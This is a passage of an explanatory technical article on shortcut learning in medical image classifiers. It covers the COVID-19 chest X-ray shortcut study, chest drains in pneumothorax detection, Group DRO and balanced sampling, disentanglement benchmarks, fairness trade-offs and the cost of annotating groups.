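# Methods against shortcut learning and their costs in clinical use

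## Shortcuts in medical image models and the four objections to their remedies

Shortcut learning is a machine-learning model's tendency to base its predictions on something that accompanies the right answer in its training data but isn't evidence for it. In medical imaging, the model is usually a classifier, a neural network that takes in a scan or photograph and outputs a score for some disease. Such a network can predict the label from a drain beside a collapsed lung or a hospital's lettering in the corner of an X-ray. It then scores very well on images from the collection it learned from but fails on patients whose images lack these cues.

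*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), a benchmark study, lists several names for shortcuts, including spurious correlations, confounders and "Clever Hans behavior" (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its questioner). It gives scanner artefacts, acquisition protocols, demographic imbalances and hospital workflows as typical sources. A *core feature* is evidence of the disease itself. A *shortcut feature* predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease, and its correlation with the label is called *spurious*.

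Researchers have developed four main kinds of remedy. The first uses a record of which training images contain the shortcut, the second edits the images, the third retrains all or part of the network, and the fourth suppresses features that seem suspiciously simple. Critics in medical imaging object that all four are impractical in a clinic, where expert time is scarce and a working model is hard to change.

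### How a classifier comes to use a shortcut

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups published networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high reported performance. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these networks had learned from positive images from one source and negative images from another. They reproduced this setup with 408 positive X-rays from an online collection of figures in scientific papers and other web sources, and 112,120 negative X-rays from a single hospital in the United States.

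During training on such a set, the network scores a small batch of images, and a formula calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the labels. The training program then shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training images, which is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). This average does not distinguish between a cloudy lung and a letter "L" printed in one hospital's typeface. The network can lower the loss by using either feature if it predicts the label, and in this collection every consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly.

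DeGrave and colleagues used the *AUROC*, the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The networks scored above 0.99 on unseen images from their training sources but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from other hospitals, losing roughly half of their advantage over chance. The lower figures come from two experiments, with the training and outside data swapped in the second. The second result is more troubling because all the training images, positive and negative, came from the same region of Spain. Smaller networks did no better on outside images. The gap also did not close when the researchers counted an outside X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

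A drop in performance does not show which feature caused it, so the researchers then altered the images. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a score, had highlighted the lungs but also image corners, the diaphragm and the laterality markers (the letters that show left and right). The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, which raised the negative image's score from odds of about one in a million to almost exactly even. Fewer than 1% of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size moved the score as far. Moving the shoulders of a negative image up into the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, also raised the score sharply.

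DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of their models' performance. DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that research groups tended to publish directions for building their models instead of the trained models, so the evidence concerns a way of building models more than any particular product. He also thought clinical use of these models was "rare or nonexistent", according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), although at least one of them, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals for purposes that remain unclear.

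### Ten thousand chest X-rays

The COVID-19 case is extreme because the shortcut matched the label in every image. More often, the two disagree in a small share of images. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 of 10,000 chest X-rays show a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. Suppose also that a model responds only to the drain.

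| Group | Images | Type | Model's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 800 | aligned | pneumothorax | 100% |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 200 | misaligned | no pneumothorax | 0% |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 180 | misaligned | pneumothorax | 0% |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 8,820 | aligned | no pneumothorax | 100% |

A *group* is the set of images with the same label and shortcut status, so one disease and one shortcut make four groups. *Aligned* cases follow the spurious correlation and *misaligned* cases break it. A *group annotation* records each image's label and whether the shortcut feature is present.

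The model classifies 9,620 of the 10,000 images correctly, an accuracy of 96.2%. Its *sensitivity*, the share of diseased cases that it flags, is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of cases without the disease that it clears, is 8,820 out of 9,000, or 98%. The AUROC, with ties counted as half, is a respectable 0.89. Yet the model misses every untreated pneumothorax, and these patients would benefit most from an alert because patients with drains already have a diagnosis. The numbers here are made up, but *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) reports this pattern in real data, with drains in most of the pneumothorax images and far worse performance on the rest.

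*Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, exposes the failure at once. Here it is zero.

A second model responds to the collapsed lung itself and is right for 95% of the images in every group, including 190 of the 200 untreated cases. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 95%. Its overall accuracy is also 95%, which is 1.2 percentage points lower than that of the model that responds only to drains, so a developer who ranks the two by overall accuracy picks the wrong one. ERM lowers a loss rather than the number of errors, but it similarly favors the drain, because the 380 misaligned images make up only 3.8% of the average. Once a network has learned to detect the drain, learning to recognize the collapsed lung can reduce its average loss only a little further.

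### Why ordinary testing misses the problem

Developers divide their images into three sets. The network learns from the *training set*. Developers use the *validation set* to choose between versions of the model, for instance to decide when to stop training. They leave the *test set* untouched until the end and publish the model's performance on it. DeGrave and colleagues followed this practice carefully, keeping each patient's X-rays in a single set and choosing the version with the highest validation AUROC. This did not prevent shortcut learning, because all three sets contained the same spurious correlation, and a shortcut that improves performance on the training set improves it equally on a validation set drawn from the same source.

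One solution is to balance the validation and test sets so that the shortcut doesn't predict the label. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) did this with artificial noise and small squares added to chest X-rays and skin photographs. The experimenters correlated the marks with the disease label in the training set but spread them evenly across both classes in the validation and test sets, so that a model that relied on a mark would score lower. They could do this because they had added the marks themselves. With real images, somebody first has to suspect a shortcut and then find enough cases where it doesn't match the label. A random test set of 1,000 images from the invented collection would contain about 20 untreated pneumothoraces, and a single error among them would change that group's accuracy by five percentage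 points.

Testing a model at a second hospital can miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. A model that uses either as a shortcut could still have a high AUROC in an external test.

Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues state in their 2024 scoping review, *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, that most current machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report nor test for shortcut learning. They went through 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analysed 37 in detail. Their statement is a judgement of the field, not a rate counted among the 37, which they had selected as papers on detecting or mitigating the problem.

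Reviews of what studies report give indirect evidence of the same pattern. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) pooled item-by-item assessments of 421 imaging studies. Each of three items was missing from at least half of the studies to which it applied: an analysis of the cases the model got wrong, methods for explaining the model's output, and the demographic and clinical make-up of the training, validation and test sets. None of these items is itself a test for shortcuts, and a team may run a check without reporting it. But a reader who wanted to know whether a pneumothorax model depends on chest drains would look for this information.

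The question still applies to newer kinds of model. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a related failure in models that take both images and text, whose accuracy is good on average but collapses on particular diagnoses.

### The four objections

The most compact statement of the case against the remedies comes from a paper at the ESANN conference in April 2026. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, write that many existing methods are impractical for diagnosis because they often require one of the following:

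- large quantities of group annotations, which demand expensive experts;
- edited data, which is hard to produce for medical images and may introduce new artefacts;
- retraining, which often needs new labels or new images;
- suppression of features on purely statistical grounds, such as low complexity, which is risky where truthfulness and interpretability are critical.

The paper makes these four objections in its introduction and doesn't quantify any of the drawbacks. It cites example methods for annotation, editing and suppression, but none for retraining. The objections also help motivate the paper's own proposal, a sparse autoencoder that mutes shortcut signals inside a trained network. Each objection still has some basis, but they need to be tested separately because a method that avoids three of them may still fail on the fourth.

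**Annotation.** The cost depends on who can annotate the images and how many need it, which in turn depends on whether a method requires group annotations for the whole training set or only for a small validation set. Diagnosing a subtle pneumothorax takes a radiologist, but noticing a chest drain may not. A harder problem, which no budget can fully solve, is that people can annotate only the shortcuts they have thought of. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that checks that sort patients by recorded attributes cannot detect properties of the image signal that are missing from clinical logs.

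**Editing.** The COVID-19 study is a reason to take the worry about artefacts seriously. DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive, and it altered the lungs, the markers and the image borders together. This was useful for exposing every difference between the two collections, which was their purpose, but the method would have failed as a way to change one feature and leave the rest alone.

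The more recent *MedQA-MM* (2026), a set of questions about medical images, repaired some of the hints that gave answers away, and human reviewers judged 45 of 46 sampled image edits valid. Where a tube, an implant or another device gave the answer away and no repair could be found, it treated the case as a candidate for exclusion rather than trying to edit the device out. The difficulty of removing a shortcut therefore seems to depend a good deal on what has to be removed.

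**Retraining.** Retraining can mean anything from starting over on a new collection to adjusting the network's final layer, so the need for new labels or images varies. When the shortcut and the label coincide perfectly, though, new images are hard to avoid. In the COVID-19 collections, two of the four possible combinations of shortcut and label had no images, and reweighting the existing images cannot supply them. Janizek told the Allen School that techniques that work for weaker associations fail in this situation. He and DeGrave accordingly told Physics World that each institution should contribute both positive and negative cases.

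**Suppression.** The objection is that a rule against simple features will remove good evidence. Radiologists look for greater opacity in both lungs in COVID-19, and a network may learn this feature as easily as a printed letter. A criterion that measures only how easily the network learns a feature cannot distinguish the two. Whether this harms patients depends on how often core features are the simple ones, which must be determined for each disease.

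### Developer, vendor, hospital

The costs of removing a shortcut look quite different depending on who wants to remove it and when, but Ahsan and colleagues write of "diagnostic settings" as if they were all the same.

A developer who has not yet released a model is in the best position to apply these remedies. The developer has the training images, the labels and the network's weights, and no patient's care depends on the current version. Every family of remedy is therefore available, and retraining takes computing time that the developer was going to use anyway. DeGrave and colleagues needed about five hours on one graphics card for each of their networks. Experts' time is still expensive, as are any images of rare groups that the developer has yet to collect. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) caution in *“Shortcuts” Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* that developers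 have so far applied the available tool kits for measuring and reducing bias largely outside medicine.

For a vendor whose model is already in use, the technical work may be the same, but the vendor has to replace the old version at every customer. It must also show that the repair has not damaged performance elsewhere, and in regulated markets it may have to satisfy a regulator. The objection to retraining is strongest in this case because of these requirements, which have little to do with new labels.

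A hospital that bought the model typically has neither the weights nor the training images, but it can audit the model with its own X-rays, its own radiologists and the model's scores. The audit again requires group annotations, though only for a test sample. At the proportions of the invented collection, a hospital that wanted 50 untreated pneumothoraces would have to go through about 2,500 X-rays. Radiology reports could shorten the search, but they would introduce the errors that come with labels nobody has checked against the image.

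If the audit shows that the model depends on drains, the hospital cannot fix the problem by changing the score threshold for alerts, which is often the only setting it can change. The model gives the 200 untreated cases the same score as the 8,820 X-rays with neither drain nor disease, so a threshold low enough to catch the 200 would flag all 10,000 images. The hospital can instead restrict the model to other uses, switch it off or press the vendor to repair it.

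## Training for the worst group: Group DRO and balanced sampling

ERM neglects the misaligned groups because they contribute so little to the average loss. A developer who has a group annotation for every training image can give these groups more weight directly. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. *Balanced sampling* still minimises the average loss, but discards or repeats images until every group is equally frequent. Both methods use the annotations only during development. The finished model takes only an X-ray as input, so a hospital doesn't have to record drains to use it.

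### One update of Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, worked out how to train large networks this way. If θ stands for the network's weights and ℓ for the loss on one image, the objective is:

minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of E[ℓ(θ) | g]

Here E[ℓ(θ) | g] is the expected loss on images from group g. "Robust" refers to changes in the mix of patients. One hospital may X-ray many patients with drains and another very few, but both see some mixture of the same four groups. The average loss on a mixture can't exceed the loss on its worst group, so lowering the worst group's loss lowers the upper bound on the average loss for every mixture.

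The algorithm gives each group a weight (separate from the weights inside the network) and repeats four steps for each batch of images:

1. Compute the average loss of each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(step size × loss).
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the network, scaling each image's influence by the weight of its group.

Suppose the four pneumothorax groups start with equal weights of 0.25, the step size is 0.5, and the network has so far learned to detect little except the drain.

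| Group | Share of ERM's average | Loss | exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 0.080 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 0.020 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 0.39 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 0.018 | 1.50 | 2.12 | 0.31 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 0.882 | 0.05 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

After one update, the two misaligned groups have 70% of the weight. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise the weight of the untreated pneumothoraces from 0.39 to 0.53. Once the network starts to recognise the collapsed lung, the loss on these cases falls and their weight stops growing.

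An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Shifting the weights gradually is more stable, and it let them prove that the algorithm converges when the loss is convex, meaning that training cannot get stuck at a solution worse than the best one. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so the evidence for them is experimental. The extra arithmetic changes the running time by less than 5%.

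### Why a perfect fit defeats the method

A large network can fit every training image by learning the drain and memorising the 380 exceptions from details peculiar to each image. Every group's loss is then close to zero, and so is the maximum. Step 2 multiplies each weight by roughly exp(0) = 1, so the weights barely change. The network is nearly perfect by the standards of both Group DRO and ERM, but it will miss the next untreated pneumothorax because it relies on the drain and has not memorised that image.

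Sagawa and colleagues showed this on three collections, none of them medical. Waterbirds consists of birds cut from photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits, the network has to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is the person's sex. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences that may contradict each other, and a network can identify many of the contradictions from words such as "never".

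The remedy is *regularisation*, which prevents the network from fitting the training data perfectly. One way is to add a penalty for large weights to the loss. For Waterbirds, the researchers made this penalty ten thousand times stronger than usual. Another is to stop training early. For the two image collections, they stopped after a single *epoch*, or pass through the training set. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

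| Collection | Regularisation | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| CelebA | standard | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| CelebA | strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
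| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| MultiNLI | standard | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

With standard settings, Group DRO helped on Waterbirds but gained nothing on CelebA and almost nothing on MultiNLI. Regularisation alone didn't solve the problem either, and on the image datasets it made ERM worse. A network that can't fit every training image must get some wrong, and errors in the rare groups add least to the average loss that ERM minimises. With strong regularisation on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% even on the training images, while Group DRO's reached 97.5%.

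Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and testing. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding a term, C/√n, to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. In the invented collection, this term would be seven times as large for the 180 images with a drain and no pneumothorax as for the 8,820 with neither. On Waterbirds, adding the term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

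Average accuracy therefore usually fell by one to three percentage points, which seems acceptable if the worst group consists of the patients who most need the alert. But the Waterbirds figures benefited from a validation set in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and on water. The researchers warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with a skewed set.

A further experiment suggests that imperfect group annotations can help a lot, provided that they track the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues withheld the sex of the people in CelebA and instead supplied a related attribute, whether the person wore lipstick, along with four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses. This gave group DRO 64 groups instead of four. Its accuracy in the worst of the original four groups was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with exact annotations and 37.8% for ERM.

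### Balanced sampling

Balanced sampling needs no new objective. Its simplest version cuts every group down to the size of the smallest. In the invented collection the smallest group has 180 images, so the developer keeps 4 × 180 = 720 of the 10,000 and discards the rest, including 98% of the X-rays with neither drain nor disease.

In the full collection, 82% of patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, compared with 2% of those without a drain. Among the 720 images, the share is 50% both with and without a drain, so the drain no longer predicts pneumothorax. A network trained on these images with ordinary ERM can lower its loss only by using other features.

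The alternative to discarding images is to repeat them. If the training program draws from each group with equal probability, then in 10,000 draws each of the 180 images in the smallest group appears about 14 times, while most of the 8,820 images in the largest group never appear. Both methods also raise the share of pneumothorax cases in the training data from 10% to 50%, so the model's scores will be too high for an ordinary ward until the developer recalibrates them.

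*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods with Group DRO on the three collections above and on CivilComments, a set of online comments, some of them toxic. The researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. Average worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ERM, 78.4% for repeating examples, 78.8% for discarding examples (SUBG) and 80.5% for Group DRO.

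Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI, where it reached 78.0% and SUBG reached 68.9%. On the other three datasets, SUBG averages 82.2% and Group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that MultiNLI differs because negation words occur in only a small part of the data, so the correlation is mild and the network has to learn other features anyway. Balancing would then discard a lot of useful data to remove a minor problem. If that's right, balancing is best suited to strong shortcuts.

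Sagawa and colleagues had reported weaker results for balancing. Drawing equally from each group came within six points of Group DRO on the image collections but did slightly worse than ERM on MultiNLI. They also constructed an example with two data points and a non-convex loss, in which Group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6 while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0. So fixed weights can't always reproduce the effect of weights that change during training. The image results of Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this difference often matters little in practice.

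SUBG needed a median of 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for Group DRO, because it trains on so few images. It also depends much less on strong regularisation, without which its worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for Group DRO and 12 for repeating images.

Idrissi and colleagues explain this with a simpler model, a linear classifier that can separate its training data perfectly. If training continues long enough, the classifier's boundary depends only on the few examples closest to it. Changing the weight of these examples doesn't move the boundary, but removing some of them does. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for support vector machines, which place their boundary by the same rule. Cutting all groups to the same size lowers the worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples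 are fairly common. A larger group contains more of these extreme examples, so it has more influence on the boundary. Neither argument is a proof about deep networks, though the experiments are consistent with both.

The most important finding for the annotation objection is that these results depend on annotations in the validation set. The researchers chose all the models behind the figures above by their worst-group accuracy on annotated validation images. When they chose by average accuracy instead, SUBG lost 10.4 points, Group DRO 14.9 and ERM 15.6. Each of these losses is larger than the difference between ERM and Group DRO.

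Careful choice of settings may also explain why ERM reached 79.7% accuracy in the worst group of CelebA in the study by Idrissi and colleagues, but only 47.8% in the best-tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, who tried fewer settings. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group annotations matter more for choosing a model than for training it. A developer with a small annotation budget should therefore spend it on the validation set first.

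### Pleural effusion and patient sex

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, a benchmark by Müller and Berens, is the most direct test of balancing on medical images. Its main clinical task is to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, in frontal X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection from Stanford. The shortcut is the patient's sex. The researchers selected training images so that half showed an effusion and half the patients were men, but 95% of the images were of men with an effusion or women without one. Men without an effusion and women with one each made up about 2.5% of the training set.

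They tested every model on three sets. The original test set kept the proportions of the public collection, and the balanced set had no correlation between sex and effusion. The inverted set reversed the training correlation, so 95% of its images came from the combinations that were rare in training. A model that relies on sex to predict effusion will do worst on the inverted set.

Müller and Berens compared rebalancing with methods that change what the network's encoder learns, but they did not test Group DRO. Their *rebalancing* repeats images from the rare groups. The *encoder* turns an image into a list of numbers, called its representation.

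*Adversarial training* attaches two classifiers to this representation, one for the disease and one for sex. The sex classifier learns to predict the patient's sex, while training adjusts the encoder to lower the disease classifier's loss and raise the sex classifier's. If this succeeds, the representation still encodes the effusion but no longer encodes the patient's sex.

*Feature disentanglement* keeps both kinds of information but stores them separately. The benchmark's encoder produced just four numbers, two for the disease and two for sex, and the training loss penalized any statistical dependence between the two pairs. The benchmark tested three versions of this penalty.

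- *Distance correlation* takes every pair of images in a batch and compares how far apart they are in the disease half with how far apart they are in the sex half. It is zero only if the halves are independent.
- *Mutual information* measures how much one half reveals about the other, and a second network has to estimate it.
- *Maximum mean discrepancy* compares the overall distributions of the two halves.

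The table gives the AUROC for pleural effusion in percent. "Sex readable" shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the disease half of the representation, or from the whole representation for adversarial training. Chance is 50%. The last column shows how long training took to converge on one graphics card.

| Method | Original | Balanced | Inverted | Sex readable | Minutes |
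|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79 | 79 | 46 | 85 | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 88 | 88 | 84 | 67 | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 83 | 83 | 64 | 69 | 19 |
| Adversarial training + rebalancing | 85 | 85 | 72 | 61 | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 79 | 79 | 49 | 76 | 14 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 88 | 88 | 85 | 54 | 3 |
| Mutual information | 88 | 88 | 85 | 52 | 52 |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 86 | 86 | 84 | 50 | 23 |
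| Maximum mean discrepancy | 74 | 74 | 49 | 82 | 5 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy + rebalancing | 82 | 82 | 77 | 60 | 1 |

ERM did slightly worse than chance on the inverted set. The patient's sex could be predicted from the disease half of its representation more accurately (85%) than the effusion could (68%). Simply repeating the rare images improved performance on both sets, raising the AUROC from 46% to 84% on the inverted set and from 79% to 88% on the original set.

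Adding distance correlation brought the inverted figure to 85%. Both figures varied by four or five points between training runs, so it made no measurable difference to diagnosis on this task, but it did make sex almost impossible to read from the representation.

Distance correlation without rebalancing hardly helped, probably because the penalty conflicts with the training data. If 95% of the images are aligned, effusion and sex are dependent in that collection, and a network can't describe both accurately in halves that are independent. Rebalancing removes the conflict. Mutual information worked well alone but took 52 minutes, about seventeen times as long as distance correlation with rebalancing.

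The benchmark had two other tasks. One used retinal scans, with drusen (small deposits under the retina) as the disease sign and an artificial image filter as the shortcut. The AUROC on the inverted set was 74% for ERM, 90% for rebalancing and 98% for rebalancing with distance correlation. The other task used images of handwritten digits, with line thickness as the shortcut, and the corresponding figures were 88%, 97% and 98%. Adding distance correlation may therefore be worthwhile for some shortcuts, although the retinal result for rebalancing alone varied by nine points between runs.

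Computing time is no obstacle to retraining here. The two methods with the best trade-offs each took two or three minutes to train on the X-rays, less than ERM, because they converged after two epochs instead of nine. The networks were small, and the times exclude the search for good settings, but even a hundredfold increase would be manageable for a developer.

The annotations were free as well. Hospitals record a patient's sex at registration, and the public collection includes it, so nobody had to look at the X-rays to sort them into groups. This makes sex a favourable case for group methods. Chest drains seldom have their own field in the record, so somebody would have to pay to have them annotated.

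Müller and Berens also varied the strength of the correlation. For the digits and the retinal scans, the methods brought little benefit until the correlation reached roughly 90%. For the X-rays, several methods helped from 70% or 85% onwards, but adversarial training without rebalancing got worse above 90%. They justify their choice of 95% by citing the COVID-19 collections. They also concede that a network may switch to another shortcut when it loses the first, which a benchmark with one known shortcut can't detect.

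### Collections with their natural correlations

Two large studies of chest X-rays left the correlations as they found them, and their results are less impressive.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, trained networks on CheXpert and on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of more than 370,000 images from Boston, to detect pneumothorax, fractures or the absence of any finding. They compared the results by sex, age and race. No method, including Group DRO, significantly outperformed balanced ERM for the worst-off group on any measure. Balanced ERM beat plain ERM only in some cases, mostly in AUROC.

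This agrees with Idrissi and colleagues that Group DRO adds little to balancing. It is weaker evidence that balancing itself does little against shortcuts, because Zhang and colleagues balanced groups defined by sex, age band or race, whereas Müller and Berens balanced groups defined by both sex and disease. In the Boston collection, 63% of the X-rays of patients aged 18 to 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 23% for patients over 80. Balancing the number of young and old patients does not remove this correlation, so a network can still use age as a shortcut.

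The natural correlations with sex are also far weaker than 95%. In the Boston data, 4.0% of the images of men and 2.8% of the images of women are labeled as showing a pneumothorax. With correlations this weak, there may be little shortcut learning to correct, which would fit Müller and Berens's finding that the benefit generally grows with the strength of the correlation.

Zhang and colleagues did find one clear harm. Some of the methods they tested add a penalty to the loss for differences in error rates between groups. A strong enough penalty removed the differences, but only by making performance worse for every group. AUROC dropped sharply and the predicted probabilities became less reliable. No group's performance improved at any penalty strength they tried. A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove that a model is better, and developers should compare each group's results before and after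 applying such a method.

They also found a reason to be careful with Group DRO in particular. A program had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. A radiologist checked 1,200 reports that it had labelled "no finding" and found that only 64.1% of those labels were right. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80, the group in which the networks also did worst. Group DRO raises the weight of any group with a high loss, whether the cause is a shortcut, a harder diagnosis or wrong labels, so here it would have concentrated training on the patients with the least reliable labels.

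Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, had more favourable results on patients from the same source as the training data. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays and compared the share of sick patients each network missed in each group. For an enlarged heart, ERM's miss rates differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap with a similar overall AUROC.

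It is less clear whether this helped the disadvantaged patients or only worsened results for the others, since overall AUROC could stay similar in either case. The result also held when Yang and colleagues measured performance by the worst group's AUROC, which is evidence against a general decline like the one Zhang and colleagues saw. But fairer models did worse on other measures. For X-rays with no finding, as error rates became more equal between groups, the reliability of the predicted probabilities differed more between groups and average precision fell.

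Zhang and colleagues tested each model only on held-out images from its own collection. Yang and colleagues also tested their Boston models on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUROC in Boston reliably had a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In 3 more, fairness in Boston had only a weak positive correlation with fairness elsewhere.

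Models trained with ordinary ERM also had this problem. One ERM model trained on Stanford data wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at nearly the same rate when tested on Stanford data. On the Boston images, the rate rose for both sexes but much more for women, resulting in a gap of 3.2 percentage points.

Adversarial training kept the smallest average gap at other hospitals, even though it had been one of the weaker methods in the effusion benchmark. The strength of the correlation may explain the difference. When 95% of the images are aligned, an encoder that removes every trace of sex is likely to remove signs of effusion too. With a weak natural correlation, much less would be lost. Yang and colleagues also found that developers who can't test at other hospitals do better to choose the model whose representation encodes the least about age, sex or race than the model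 with the smallest gap on their own data. This again requires knowing these attributes for their own patients.

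## Chest drains in pneumothorax detection: what group labels cost

Chest drains are among the best documented of the shortcuts that somebody has to look for in the images, unlike a patient's sex. Researchers have labelled drains in several public collections with the help of radiologists, students, written reports and other neural networks, so it is possible to compare how much work the labels take and how reliable they are.

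### How a radiologist found the shortcut

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* examined a network that another researcher had trained on ChestX-ray14. This dataset contains 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled for 14 findings. A radiologist reviewed examples of the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then recorded whether each pneumothorax in the test set had one. The AUROC was 0.87 for all pneumothoraces, 0.94 for those with drains and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated.

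Reviewing errors takes little effort, but it only works if the reviewer notices the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore also used an algorithm to cluster the pneumothorax images by the network's representation of them. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and in 84% of those in a cluster with few. A reviewer comparing the two clusters would probably notice the difference. But on a collection of bone X-rays, the same method produced clusters that hardly differed in how common the subgroups of interest were.

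Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) found the same weakness in networks trained on Stanford's CheXpert dataset in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*. The table compares the AUROC for pneumothoraces with and without drains in both studies.

| Training images | Test images | With drains | Without drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | NIH | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.77 |
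| CheXpert | NIH | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images narrowed the gap on CheXpert only from ten points to eight. The tests by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues were fairly easy because they included no CheXpert or NIH patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. The networks never had to rank an X-ray of an untreated pneumothorax above one that showed a drain and no pneumothorax, which is the hardest comparison for a model that relies on drains.

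The shortcut can also look like a sex bias. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) examined CheXpert images in *Slicing Through Bias*. Among patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men and 14.7% of the women had a drain. Their networks performed significantly differently for men and women on ordinary test images, but the difference was not significant when both sexes had the same share of drains in the test set. Balancing the training set by sex alone would therefore have addressed the wrong cause.

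### Does the label need an expert?

Ahsan and colleagues object that group annotations demand expensive experts. For drains, the evidence is mostly against them.

Two data science students with no experience of medical imaging labelled the CheXpert images for Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues. They used published medical articles to learn what drains look like. They worked independently, then discussed their disagreements and discarded any images they still couldn't agree on. They stopped when they had 300 pneumothoraces with drains.

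Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) did this on a larger scale in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*. Two of the researchers, neither with a medical background, labelled 3,709 pneumothorax images from the NIH collection. They could mark an image as uncertain, and the final set kept only the 3,543 images (96%) on which both were certain.

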